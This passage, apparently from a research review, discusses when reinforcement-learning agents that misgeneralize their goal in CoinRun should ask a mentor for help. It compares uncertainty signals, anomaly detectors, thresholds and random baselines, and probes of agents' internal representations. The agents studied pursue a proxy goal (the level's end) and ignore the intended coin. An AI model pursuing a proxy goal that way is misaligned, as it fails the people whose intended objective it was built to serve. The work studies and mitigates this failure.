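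Their example uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network gave a maximum probability of 1.0 to one of these photographs and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belonged to none of its categories. The log-sum-exp values, 11.19 and 7.11, are much easier to tell apart. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images across six sets using the maximum probability, and 33% using the energy. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes energy scores as a response to the overconfidence of both raw probabilities and raw logits.

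It is less clear that the level of the logits would help a game-playing agent. Adding a constant to all the logits changes neither a classifier's usual training loss nor PPO's policy objective, so training does not set this constant directly. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but their argument is about a classifier learning correct labels. The photographs and house numbers in their tests also come from different collections, whereas a shifted CoinRun level uses the same pictures as a training level.

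The sign of the energy is also easy to get wrong. Danesh and colleagues define their confidence score as the negative log-sum-exp in their main text and as the log-sum-exp in their appendix. Only the appendix version is higher for inputs on which the network is confident. An agent that used the main-text version and asked for help when the score was low would ask about the situations it knows best.

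### Ensembles and anomaly detectors

An ensemble of $M$ networks makes it possible to measure disagreement. If network $m$ gives the action probabilities $p^{(m)}$, their average is $\bar p$, and $H$ is the entropy, a standard measure is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big).$$

Suppose one network gives jumping a probability of 0.9 and walking 0.1, and a second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network's entropy is 0.325 nats, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.368. If both networks gave jumping and walking 0.5 each, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. An agent that uses $D$ therefore asks only when its networks' predictions differ, like Cohen and colleagues' imitator. The disagreement is also zero when every network gives walking past the coin a probability of 1.

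Anomaly detectors ignore the choice of action and check whether the input is unusual. Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trains a separate network $\phi$ that maps each input to a point. Training pulls the points for normal data into as small a sphere as possible around a center $c$. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from the center, often squared:

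$$s(x) = \|\phi(x)-c\|^2.$$

Trinh and colleagues trained two versions of Deep SVDD on observations from standard CoinRun levels. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the output of the base agent's penultimate layer, the features from which the agent computes its logits. Danesh and colleagues added the action probabilities as a third input and tried all seven combinations of the three.

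Anything unusual on the screen can affect a score computed from raw images, and, as with pixel distance, uncommon terrain may raise it more than a misplaced coin does. Internal features leave out some of this irrelevant variation, but they may also leave out the coin. Training rewards the agent for telling gaps from solid ground, but the agent can do well without tracking the coin if it is always at the end of the level. Moving the coin may then barely change the features, and therefore the score.

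### Doubt about an action and ambiguity about a goal

To see what an action probability would have to contain to be useful for this purpose, imagine an agent that assigns a probability $P(g)$ to each possible goal $g$ and knows the policy $\pi_g$ that a skilled player with that goal would follow. It could mix these policies:

$$p(a\mid x) = \sum_g P(g)\,\pi_g(a\mid x).$$

Suppose the agent considers "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" equally likely to be the correct goal. On a training level, the policy for each goal walks right with probability 0.95, so the mixture of the two does too. Its entropy is low even though the goal is still ambiguous. When the agent reaches a coin on a platform, the coin policy jumps with probability 0.95 and the other policy with probability 0.05. The mixture then jumps with probability 0.5, so the entropy rises and the agent asks for help when the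 two goals require different actions.

PPO does not build this mixture. If its single policy has only learned to go right, it can also give walking a probability of 0.95 at the platform, so a confident action is not evidence that the goal is settled.

Low confidence is also weak evidence that a goal is ambiguous. If an agent can clear a gap equally well by jumping now or one frame later, it may give each option a probability of 0.5 even when its goal is certain. Plaut distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which cannot be reduced (as with a coin flip), from epistemic uncertainty, which more information would reduce. Ambiguity about a goal is epistemic because the designer can resolve it. The entropy of a single policy doesn't separate the two kinds, and in a PPO agent it may not reflect the goal at all.

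The action-based signals can still react to a shift for other reasons. In training, the level always ended when the agent reached the coin by the wall, so the agent never experienced being at a bare wall with the level still running. Its action probabilities might well spread out there, but by then it may have passed the coin long ago.

### Setting the threshold

Maximum logits are not comparable between networks, since one network might produce 2 and another 20 in the same frame. Researchers therefore calibrate each signal against the agent's own behavior in training. Trinh and colleagues ran the base agent on standard CoinRun levels, recorded every score at every step, and used percentiles of these scores as thresholds. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the maximum probability, for example, the agent asks for help whenever its maximum probability is lower than it was on 80% of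 training steps.

For entropy and Deep SVDD, a high score indicates uncertainty. An agent that asks when its Deep SVDD score is above the 80th percentile would ask on 20% of training steps, and raising the percentile makes it ask less often.

Percentile thresholds also remove part of the distortion from redundant actions. If equivalent actions raised the entropy by the same amount in every frame, the threshold would rise by that amount too, and the agent would ask for help in the same frames as before. But the number of equivalent actions varies between frames. For example, pressing jump may do nothing while the character is in the air. An agent that uses entropy may therefore ask for help in some frames only because more of its actions have the same effect there.

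The recorded scores have to come from all parts of a level, because a threshold set from the opening frames would be badly wrong for the rest of the game. In StarPilot, another game in the same collection, Keshari measured an average entropy of 2.15 nats over the first 1,024 states of an evaluation and 1.58 nats over a sample of all the states visited.

The spacing of the candidate thresholds also matters. Danesh and colleagues collected scores from 64 training runs and tried every tenth percentile from 0 to 100 as a threshold. For Deep SVDD, they instead spaced the thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores. If a few frames have extreme scores, most of these evenly spaced thresholds fall in a range with hardly any data, and the agent behaves almost the same under all of them.

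Calibrating the threshold on training levels also provides a way to test whether the misplaced coin makes the agent less certain. The threshold is set so that the agent asks for help on 20% of training steps. If the agent is less certain on shifted levels, it should ask on more than 20% of steps there. This did not happen in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. For the action-based signals, a threshold at the $p$th percentile led to requests on very nearly $p$% of test steps.

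This match rules out a large overall reaction to the shift, but not a small one at the right moments. Suppose a misplaced coin affects the best action on 10% of steps, and the agent asks on half of those steps and on 20% of the others. The overall rate would be 23%, and the difference from 20% is easy to miss on a graph. A higher rate would not prove success either, since the extra requests could all come from an agent standing at the wall. A more direct test would compare frames where a misplaced coin is in view with frames where it isn't.

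### Return against the request rate

The request rate, which Trinh and colleagues call the ask-for-help percentage, is the share of time steps on which the agent asks for help. Each threshold produces one request rate and one average return. Plotting average return against request rate for a series of thresholds gives a curve that starts at the base agent's return at 0% and ends at the mentor's return at 100%. In CoinRun, where the return on a level is either 10 or 0, an average return of 7.5 means that the coin was collected on 75% of levels.

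The curve lets readers compare two signals at the same request rate without deciding how heavily to penalize a request. A signal that gives a higher return at every rate is better whatever the penalty. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much help is available. The area under a curve summarizes it in one number. So does the score Danesh and colleagues use, which penalizes the agent for each request.

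Any method that uses the mentor at all will usually beat the base agent, so the comparison needs a reference that uses the mentor without using any information. The simplest is to hand over whole levels at random. Before each level, the agent makes one draw. With probability $p$ the mentor plays the entire level, and otherwise the base agent does. The expected return is

$$R(p) = (1-p)\,R_{\text{base}} + p\,R_{\text{mentor}} = R_{\text{base}} + p\,(R_{\text{mentor}}-R_{\text{base}}).$$

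Choosing at random which levels to hand to the mentor gives a straight line from the base agent's return to the mentor's. If the base agent averages 6 and the mentor 9, handing over a random quarter of the levels gives an average of $6 + 0.25 \times 3 = 6.75$. An uncertainty signal whose curve lies below this line is worse than choosing at random, even if it improves on the base agent at every point.

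The line is straight only if the request rate is computed within each level and then averaged. A level that the mentor plays then counts as 100%, a level that the base agent plays counts as 0%, and the average is $p$. Pooling the steps of all levels can bend the line. If the base agent takes 300 steps on average because it gets stuck at the wall, and the mentor takes 100, then handing over half the levels puts the mentor in control for only a quarter of all steps. The random policy still earns 7.5, but its request rate is now 25% instead of 50%. A signal that earned 7 at a rate of 25% would then be worse than random instead of better.

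It is often clearer to state a result as the share of the gap between base agent and mentor that a method closes:

$$G = \frac{R - R_{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{mentor}} - R_{\text{base}}}.$$

Cobbe and colleagues rescale returns the same way to compare games, but they use fixed constants for each game instead of the two agents' returns. On the straight line, $G$ equals the request rate, so a request rate of 25% closes a quarter of the gap. In the example, a signal that reached a return of 8 at that request rate would close two thirds of the gap. $G$ is negative if help makes things worse, and it can exceed 1 if the agent and mentor together score higher than the mentor alone. It becomes unreliable when the gap is small. With a gap of 1.2 points, an error of 0.1 in the measured return changes $G$ by about 8 percentage points.

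The straight line does not describe a random baseline that draws at every step. If each draw brings only one action from the mentor, the base agent may undo that action on the next step, which can put the return below the line, or a single jump may be enough to reach the coin, which can put it above.

If the mentor takes over for the rest of the level after the first successful draw, the chance that this has happened after $t$ steps is $1-(1-q)^t$, where $q$ is the probability of success per step. With $q = 0.01$, the chance is 39% after 50 steps and nearly 100% after 1,000. The draws do not depend on what is on the screen, but the mentor is still much more likely to take over on a level where the agent has been stuck for a long time.

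When the agent hands control to the mentor for the rest of a level, only the first threshold crossing matters. If the uncertainty signal has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each step, the agent will hand over 63% of levels within 100 steps. The percentile used to set the threshold therefore doesn't predict the request rate, which has to be measured.

### Requests per step, per level and per lifetime

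Two agents can have the same request rate and make very different demands on a mentor. Over 100 levels of 100 steps each, an agent that asks for ten separate actions on every level makes 1,000 requests and interrupts the mentor on all 100 levels. An agent that hands over the first ten levels completely makes ten requests and leaves the mentor free for the other 90. Both have a request rate of 10%. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that switching control back and forth has its own drawbacks, and suggest that longer periods of help would be more realistic.

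In Plaut's description of the 2026 CoinRun experiment, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The agent makes at most one request per level, but every step after it adds to the request rate, so the rate also depends on when the agent asks. On a 100-step level, a request at step 10 takes up about 90 steps of the mentor's time, while one at step 90 takes up about ten. An agent that always asks late has a low request rate, but whether it still gets the coin depends on whether the mentor can go back for it.

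The theorems about ideal learners count requests over the agent's whole lifetime, and the request rate falls toward zero because the learner keeps the answers. A CoinRun base agent doesn't keep the answers, so if it asks for help on 10% of steps, it makes about 100,000 single-action requests in its first million steps and about as many in the next million.

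## The 2024 CoinRun experiment: borrowing one action at a time

Trinh and colleagues presented their CoinRun experiment in 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Each time their agent asked for help, a mentor chose one action for it, and then the agent played on by itself. With this help, the agent got the coin more often, but none of the uncertainty signals used to decide when to ask did better than choosing at random at each step.

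### A trained agent and a trained mentor

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with PPO. The base agent trained on standard levels, and the mentor trained on levels where the coin is at a random spot. The mentor stands in for a person who knows the right action, so the team could run thousands of levels without needing a person to answer questions. But the mentor sometimes fails, so a better mentor could achieve a higher return.

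The team ran each experiment on 1,000 shifted levels. Whenever the base agent's uncertainty signal crossed its threshold, the mentor chose the action for that one step, and then the base agent resumed control. The team wanted methods that anyone could add to an agent that was already trained. Some earlier systems instead trained the agent to ask for help, for example by making a request one of its possible actions and penalizing each request.

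A single borrowed jump may be enough to reach a coin on a platform, but one borrowed action helps much less once the character is at the right-hand wall. Suppose the coin is 40 steps to the character's left and the base agent asks for help on 60% of timesteps. Each mentor action moves the character one step left, and each base agent action moves it one step right. The character then moves a net 20 steps left every 100 timesteps, so it needs 200 timesteps to reach the coin. If the base agent asks on half the timesteps or fewer, the character will hardly get away from the wall.

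Trinh and colleagues report the returns as curves, without a table of values, so their results are best read as a ranking. Small gaps between methods mean little. If an agent gets the coin on about 70% of 1,000 levels, a difference between two independent runs must be at least about 4 percentage points, or 0.4 points of return, to be distinguishable from chance. The paper also describes only one base agent and one mentor, so a second training run might change the order of methods with similar returns.

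### Requests at the right-hand wall

Asking for help improved the base agent's performance with all five signals computed from its action probabilities or logits, even when it asked very rarely. The five signals did not differ significantly from one another. Since the two logit signals did no better than the rest, the overall level of the logits, which helps image classifiers flag unfamiliar photographs, did not help here.

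The base agent asked for help most often at the far right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was what differed from training. Trinh and colleagues argue that waiting until after the mistake essentially defeats the purpose of asking. In CoinRun a late request only wastes time, but a robot that asks after breaking a vase can't undo the damage.

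One interpretation in the paper is that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent never stood at a bare wall in training, so PPO never adjusted the agent's action probabilities for that situation. A coin on a platform halfway along the level leaves no comparable gap in training, because the agent has practiced running and jumping over that kind of terrain many times.

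The close match between threshold percentile and request rate comes from a graph by Trinh and colleagues whose caption does not specify the environment. The graph most likely shows shifted levels, because the text introducing it describes requests on those levels, and on training levels the match would hold by construction. If so, the action-based signals barely responded to the shift overall.

If the wall does trigger extra requests but the overall rate is unchanged, the agent must ask less often elsewhere. Suppose the threshold is at the 20th percentile, the character spends a quarter of its steps at the wall, and the agent asks on half of those. These requests take up 12.5% of all steps, so to keep the total at 20%, the agent can ask on only 10% of the others. It would then ask half as often as it did in training on the stretch before the wall, which contains the misplaced coin.

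### Anomaly detectors and random requests

Because the action-based requests came so late, Trinh and colleagues looked for anomalies in the agent's observations. They expected the anomaly detector Deep SVDD to give high scores to frames with a coin in the middle of the level, since no such frame occurs in training.

The version that took raw images barely beat the action-based signals. The team suggests this may be because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background pattern, the ground colors and the monsters. The version that took the base agent's internal features did clearly better, and its requests came throughout the level instead of only at the end. But the team found no correlation between those requests and a coin appearing in the middle.

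This version's only advantage may have been that it spread the requests out. As a control, the team had the base agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. This random baseline significantly outperformed the action-based signals and did about as well as the detectors.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because more of them come early. Suppose the agent asks at random on 10% of steps and a coin is within reach for ten steps. The chance that the mentor chooses at least one of those ten actions is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help during those steps.

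The mentor may also be less useful at the wall. The screen shows only part of the level, so the coin may be out of view by then. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and chose each action from a single frame. If the mentor works the same way, it must choose a direction without seeing the coin or having any record of passing it.

A character that reaches the wall after 100 steps and stays until the limit of 1,000 spends 90% of its time there, so even random requests would mostly occur there. The paper does not give request rates for each part of the level, so it is unclear how much of the clustering of requests at the wall is due to time alone. But if time were the whole explanation, the action-based signals should have done about as well as random requests, and they did worse.

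In a summary for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the UC Berkeley institute where Plaut works, Trinh and colleagues answer "mostly yes" to the question of whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but they note substantial weaknesses in the current methods. Access to a mentor mitigates the problem, because even the random baseline, which requests help regardless of what is on the screen, raised the return. Using uncertainty signals to time the requests brought no measurable improvement over random timing, and the action-based signals did worse than random. This ranking may be specific to borrowing single actions, since maximum probability was one of the two best methods when Plaut's group later let the mentor keep control for the rest of the level.

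### Two skylines

The weak results could mean that the signals were poor, or that no policy for asking could do much better in this game. To find out, Trinh and colleagues trained two skylines, policies for asking that learn on the shifted levels with the mentor present. At every step, a skyline chooses between the base agent's action and the mentor's, and PPO makes the choices that lead to coins more likely. Skylines are useful only for comparison, because a designer who had the shifted levels in advance could train the base agent on them instead.

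Human judgment would be a poor guide to when an AI agent needs help. Duo-AI's *Skyline*, a documentation page for a software package for such experiments, explains that people may find this hard to tell because situations that are difficult for the agent may be easy for a human, and vice versa.

One skyline took the game's images as input, and the other took only the base agent's internal features, from its penultimate layer. Both did better than the mentor playing alone, and far better than every signal and the random baseline. Switching between two flawed players can work better than using either alone if they fail in different places. For example, the base agent might clear wide gaps more reliably, while the mentor more reliably turns toward the coin. The skylines were also trained with a reward on the shifted levels, so they could learn the mentor's weaknesses as well as the base agent's.

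The two skylines asked at very different moments:

| What the skyline saw | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The base agent's features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

Every shifted level contains a coin, so "present" presumably means visible on the screen. On that reading, the image skyline asked for help only while the coin was in view, and it let the base agent act on almost nine in ten of those steps. If the coin is visible on 30% of steps, the skyline's overall request rate is 3.4%. The base agent already runs, jumps and dodges well enough, and needs correcting only at the few steps where its route differs from the route to the coin.

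The feature skyline tended to ask for help near ledges, where the agent must choose whether to walk on or jump, and how high and far to jump. A sizable share of its training levels had the coin on a ledge. Asking there is a good strategy for a policy that cannot see the coin, because the mentor can see it and will land the character in the right place. If the coin is again visible on 30% of steps, this skyline's overall request rate would be 11.2%, about three times the image skyline's.

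A signal calibrated only on training levels could not have produced the ledge strategy, because ledges are common in training and therefore not anomalous. The skyline needed the reward on shifted levels to learn that ledges mattered.

### Does the network represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude from the feature skyline that the base agent's internal features do not encode the coin's existence. They think PPO fails to represent parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. If they are right, no signal computed from these features can depend on the coin.

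This would explain why the action-based signals and Deep SVDD on features did not react to the coin. It cannot explain why Deep SVDD on raw images failed, because the coin is in the image and the image skyline learned to respond to it. Plaut, who now calls the 2024 work preliminary, hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler shift than those researchers usually test detectors on, which fits this case better. If the shift is too subtle for the detector, the detector needs improving, but if the agent's network doesn't represent the coin, the agent has to be trained differently.

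The evidence about the features is indirect because it comes from how one skyline behaved. PPO trains a skyline to collect coins, and the skyline can settle on asking near ledges because that works well and is easy to learn, even if the features contain a little information about the coin. The percentages in the table are also ambiguous. The feature skyline asked less than half as often with the coin present as with it absent. This could be because frames that show a coin happen to show fewer ledges where the agent needs help, or because the features do contain some information about the coin. Comparing pairs of frames that are identical except for the coin would distinguish the two explanations.

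The penultimate layer is also only one place to look, because a network could detect the coin in an early layer and lose the information before the last ones. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a coin detector in an early layer of an agent they had trained with PPO on the original version of CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The researchers split the activity of the third layer into components and collected the patches of game images that activated each component most. One component responded strongly to coins.

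They also measured how much each component contributed to the critic's estimate, which in this game is roughly the chance of finishing the level. Coins usually contributed positively. In one frame, the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step.

Such a detector does not prevent goal misgeneralization. When the coin is moved, the same network still heads for the right-hand end and ignores the coin unless it happens to run into it. Hilton and colleagues point out that the contributions are hard to interpret because the coin component came from levels in which the coin always sat at the end. Suppose the critic's estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for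 the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both fit the training levels equally well and give different estimates only when someone moves the coin, so the ambiguity between the two goals exists inside the network too.

The evidence from the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained is similarly mixed. The critic's estimate did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. But when the researchers calculated which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to, the end wall stood out, and occasionally the coin did too. They acknowledge that the coin may have been somewhat important to the critic. The critic and the policy share convolutional layers but are separate outputs, so neither result establishes what the action probabilities depend on.

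Failing to find a feature in one part of a network is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Hilton and colleagues showed this with saws, one of the game's hazards. They edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the saw component they had found, and the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the saws invisible to the unedited network, the share was 32.20%. The edited network was still avoiding many saws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers did not make the same edit for coins, which on shifted levels would show whether the policy uses the coin component at all.

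### A network that represents the goal and still misses it

An agent that runs past the intended goal may still represent that goal in its network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

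Mini and colleagues studied the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split in about 5,000 mazes. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent's choice therefore depends predictably on the layout, and the straight-line distance to the cheese matters even after accounting for the length of the path.

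About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a map of 16 by 16 values. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether later layers use this information, they replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 values to a large number often made the agent ignore the real cheese and head for a spot the researchers had picked.

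Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. The agent represents the intended goal in several places and acts on it in many mazes, but still pursues the proxy in others. An uncertainty signal in such a network could in principle respond to the conflict between the cheese and the corner, because the network contains the information needed to detect it.

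Training gave the CoinRun agent less incentive to develop anything similar. The cheese moved around within its corner during training, so tracking it got the maze agent to the reward sooner, whereas the coin was always at the wall. Small variations in the coin's position are enough to change this. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later pursued coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. PPO can clearly teach a network of this kind to pursue coins when doing so increases reward, but neither result shows what features an agent learns without such variation.

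Hilton and colleagues hypothesize that networks develop recognizable features for whatever varies enough in training. When the researchers trained an agent on only 100 levels, most of the recognizable features disappeared, and the agent completed about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% after training on 100,000. The layouts of standard CoinRun levels vary a great deal, but the coin's position relative to the wall does not. A network trained on them might therefore develop a feature for coins beside walls without one for coins in general. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

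Learning one useful feature can also interfere with learning another. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to find an object of a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They trained most of these agents on a second object, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first. If the second object shared a feature with the first, the agents valued the shared feature more strongly, and the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap.

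Something similar may happen in CoinRun. Moving right brings the agent closer to the reward on every training level, so a policy that already moves right may gain little from also valuing the coin. This is a conjecture, because Brown and Young measured only their agents' behavior, without examining the networks, and their agents learned the competing features in separate stages. Results about which features agents prefer may also not transfer between games. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely on shape more than color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, chose by color.

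### What a direct test would involve

To check whether a network contains some piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict the information from the network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to study an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. The probes predict which squares the agent will move onto and in which direction it will push each box. Because a probe might learn to work out the answer by itself, the study includes a comparison to check that the information was already in the activations.

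For CoinRun, a probe would take the base agent's penultimate-layer features on shifted levels and predict whether a coin is in view, and where. The frames with and without a coin would have to show similar terrain, or the probe could score well by recognizing ledges. If the probe succeeded, the conclusion that the features omit the coin would be wrong, and the problem would be that the signals don't use that information. If it failed on the penultimate layer but succeeded on an earlier one, the network would be detecting the coin and then discarding that information, and Deep SVDD could take its input from the earlier layer instead.

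A probe can also find information that the policy never uses, so a full test would involve changing the activations and checking whether the agent's actions change, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze.

Whether the agent's network represents the coin affects what kind of failure this is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a language model's internal map of a grid world and judges the model's moves against that map instead of the real grid. An agent can miss its target because its map is wrong, even if its moves make sense on that map. By the same reasoning, a CoinRun agent whose network does not represent the coin runs past it because it cannot tell that the coin is there. An agent that represents the coin and still runs past it is pursuing something else. The two agents behave the same way on screen, but only the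 second could ask for help at the right moment without new features or a separate view of the image.

Deep SVDD could take its features from a world model instead of from the policy network. A world model is a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next, so it has to keep track of objects whether or not they affect the reward. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that simple probes can read the state of a game from the activations of world models, and that changing those activations changes the predictions accordingly. Deep SVDD would still need to score a familiar coin in an unfamiliar place as more unusual than the new terrain in every CoinRun level.

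## The 2026 CoinRun experiment: handing over for the rest of the level

In the 2024 experiment, asking for help at the right-hand wall achieved little, because the mentor chose one action and the base agent then resumed control. In the follow-up, a single request gives the mentor control until the level ends. Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the follow-up in *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert*. In February 2026 the paper was under submission and available only on request, but Plaut, a co-author, summarized its design and CoinRun results in the research agenda.

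### What a handover changes

Plaut accepts that returning control to the agent can be practical in some cases, but is most interested in high-stakes work, where the mentor should take over whenever uncertainty is substantial. The agenda's examples of such mentors include a doctor supervising surgical robots and a backup driver in a self-driving car.

Handover makes late requests far more useful. Suppose the character reaches the wall after 100 steps and has left the coin 40 steps behind. Under the 2024 rules, the character might never get away from the wall. With a handover, the mentor has up to 900 steps to walk back 40. The mentor may not be able to see the coin from the wall, but a mentor trained on levels with randomly placed coins would have earned nothing by staying there, so PPO would probably have reinforced turning back.

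However, needless requests waste more of the mentor's time, because the mentor plays the rest of a level that the base agent might have finished on its own.

### The results

Plaut's figure plots average return against request rate for six ways of deciding when to ask. Five use the maximum probability, the maximum logit, an ensemble, Deep SVDD on raw images, and Deep SVDD on the base agent's internal features. The sixth, called Heuristic, asks with a fixed probability $q$ at every step, whatever is on the screen. The figure compares all six with a straight line for handing over whole levels at random, which Plaut labels Random.

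Heuristic and maximum probability were the two best methods, and Plaut describes Heuristic as the best. The ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat Random. Plaut judged that every method had "moderate success at best".

The return axis in the figure is marked from 8.2 to 9.6. If both agents' returns lie in that range, the base agent collected the coin on at least about 80% of the shifted levels without any help. This is much higher than the 59% Armstrong and colleagues measured for their standard agent, and Plaut does not explain the difference. In that case, the mentor's help could raise the return by at most about 1.4 points.

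The gap is so small that close results are hard to rank. If each point on a curve averaged 1,000 levels, as in the 2024 experiment, two independent success rates near 90% would have to differ by about 2.6 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. That difference equals 0.26 points of return, nearly a fifth of the gap.

A good signal could still do much better than handing over levels at random. If the base agent averages 8.2 and the mentor 9.6, handing over a random 18% of levels would raise the average to about 8.45. Handing over exactly the 18% on which the base agent would miss the coin would raise it to about 9.9, provided the mentor does as well on those levels as on the rest.

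Because the ensemble and Deep SVDD performed poorly, Plaut suggests that established methods for detecting unusual inputs may not carry over to goal misgeneralization. Benchmarks for these methods can involve very different kinds of change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), for example, covers sensor malfunctions, disturbances and slow shifts in the environment. A broken sensor can corrupt the whole observation, while a misplaced coin changes very few pixels.

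Handover may also have hurt the detectors because one high score is now enough to hand over the level, and unusual terrain can raise a Deep SVDD score. If that terrain has nothing to do with whether the agent will miss the coin, the agent is in effect choosing levels at random. Its results should then fall close to the Random line, however well the detector recognizes strange terrain. This is an inference, which Czempin's group could check by recording what was on the screen when each detector triggered a request.

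### Two policies called random

The two CoinRun experiments seem to disagree. In 2024, no uncertainty signal beat "the random baseline", and maximum probability did clearly worse than it. In 2026, maximum probability beat "Random". But the names refer to different policies:

| How the agent decides | Name in 2024 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A draw at every step, with the same probability each time | Random baseline | Heuristic |
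| One draw before the level starts | Not among the methods reported | Random |

In both experiments, a draw at every step did at least as well as any signal the team computed from the agent or the image. Maximum probability rose from well below the draw at every step in 2024 to second place behind it in 2026. Deep SVDD on internal features roughly matched the draw at every step in 2024, but in 2026 it did not even beat one draw per level.

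The most likely reason maximum probability did better in 2026 is that a request at the wall brought more help. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, most of the action-based requests came at the wall, and the mentor chose only one action in response to each. In 2026, the mentor would have taken over for the rest of the level after the first request.

A character standing at the wall of a shifted level has almost always missed the coin, so an agent that asks for help only there almost never interrupts the mentor on a level it was about to finish. A signal that reacts to a bare wall would therefore pick out the levels that need help, except those where the character dies before reaching the wall.

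This explanation is an inference, because Plaut does not say in the summary where in the level the agents asked for help. The two experiments may also have used different trained networks. Running the 2026 agents under both the single-action and the handover rules would show how much of the change in ranking comes from the handover itself.

### Why asking at a fixed rate works

Heuristic uses no information about the coin, the wall or the agent's confidence. It works because the chance that the agent has asked for help by step $t$, which is $1-(1-q)^t$, keeps rising while the agent is stuck.

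With $q = 0.005$, this chance is 26% by step 60 and 92% by step 500. The agent hands over about a quarter of the levels that it would finish in 60 steps and nearly all of those on which it is still at the wall after 500. The choice of $q$ determines how sharply the two groups separate:

| Chance of asking per step ($q$) | Has asked by step 60 | Has asked by step 500 | Has asked by step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
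| 0.001 | 6% | 39% | 59% |
| 0.005 | 26% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 70% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If $q$ is very small, the agent rarely interrupts the mentor but gets no help on many levels where it is stuck. If $q$ is large, the mentor soon takes over almost everywhere.

To compare Heuristic with Random, suppose the base agent runs into the coin by step 60 on 80 of 100 shifted levels. On the other 20, it passes the coin, reaches the wall at step 100 and stays there until the level times out at step 1,000. Suppose also that the mentor can always get the coin if it has 100 steps left. With $q = 0.005$, Heuristic hands over about 21 of the 80 easy levels and nearly all of the 20 hard ones, so it makes about 41 handovers and gets about 100 coins. With the same number of handovers, Random would hand over only about 8 of the hard levels and get about 88 coins.

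The comparison favors Heuristic even more if the request rate counts time steps. When the agent hands over an easy level, it does so about halfway through on average, so the mentor plays only the second half. On a hard level, if the agent hands over at step 300 and the mentor plays for 60 steps, the mentor controls 17% of the level. Plaut describes the rate only as how often the agent asks, which could also mean the share of levels handed over. In that case, each late rescue counts as a full handover, and the comparison favors Heuristic less.

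In everyday terms, Plaut writes, an agent that has worked on a task for a while without solving it should probably ask for help. An agent could follow that advice more directly with a timer. In the example, an agent that asks for help whenever a level is still running at step 200 would hand over only the 20 hard levels and still end up with 100 coins. The designer can set the timer without knowing about the shift, based on how long the base agent takes on training levels. Plaut's figure does not include a timer, which would be a harder baseline for the uncertainty signals to beat than Heuristic.

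In the same example, a signal that crossed its threshold only at the wall would collect the same 100 coins as Heuristic with half as many handovers. Maximum probability did no better than Heuristic, so it must fall well short of such a signal. It may trigger many requests before the wall, or fail to react to the wall on some levels.

A random draw at every step therefore did well in both experiments, but for nearly opposite reasons. When the mentor supplied only single actions, Trinh and colleagues suspect the draw helped because some requests came early, while the agent could still turn toward the coin. When the mentor takes over for the rest of the level, the requests that matter most can come hundreds of steps after the agent has passed the coin.

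### When the proxy goal does harm

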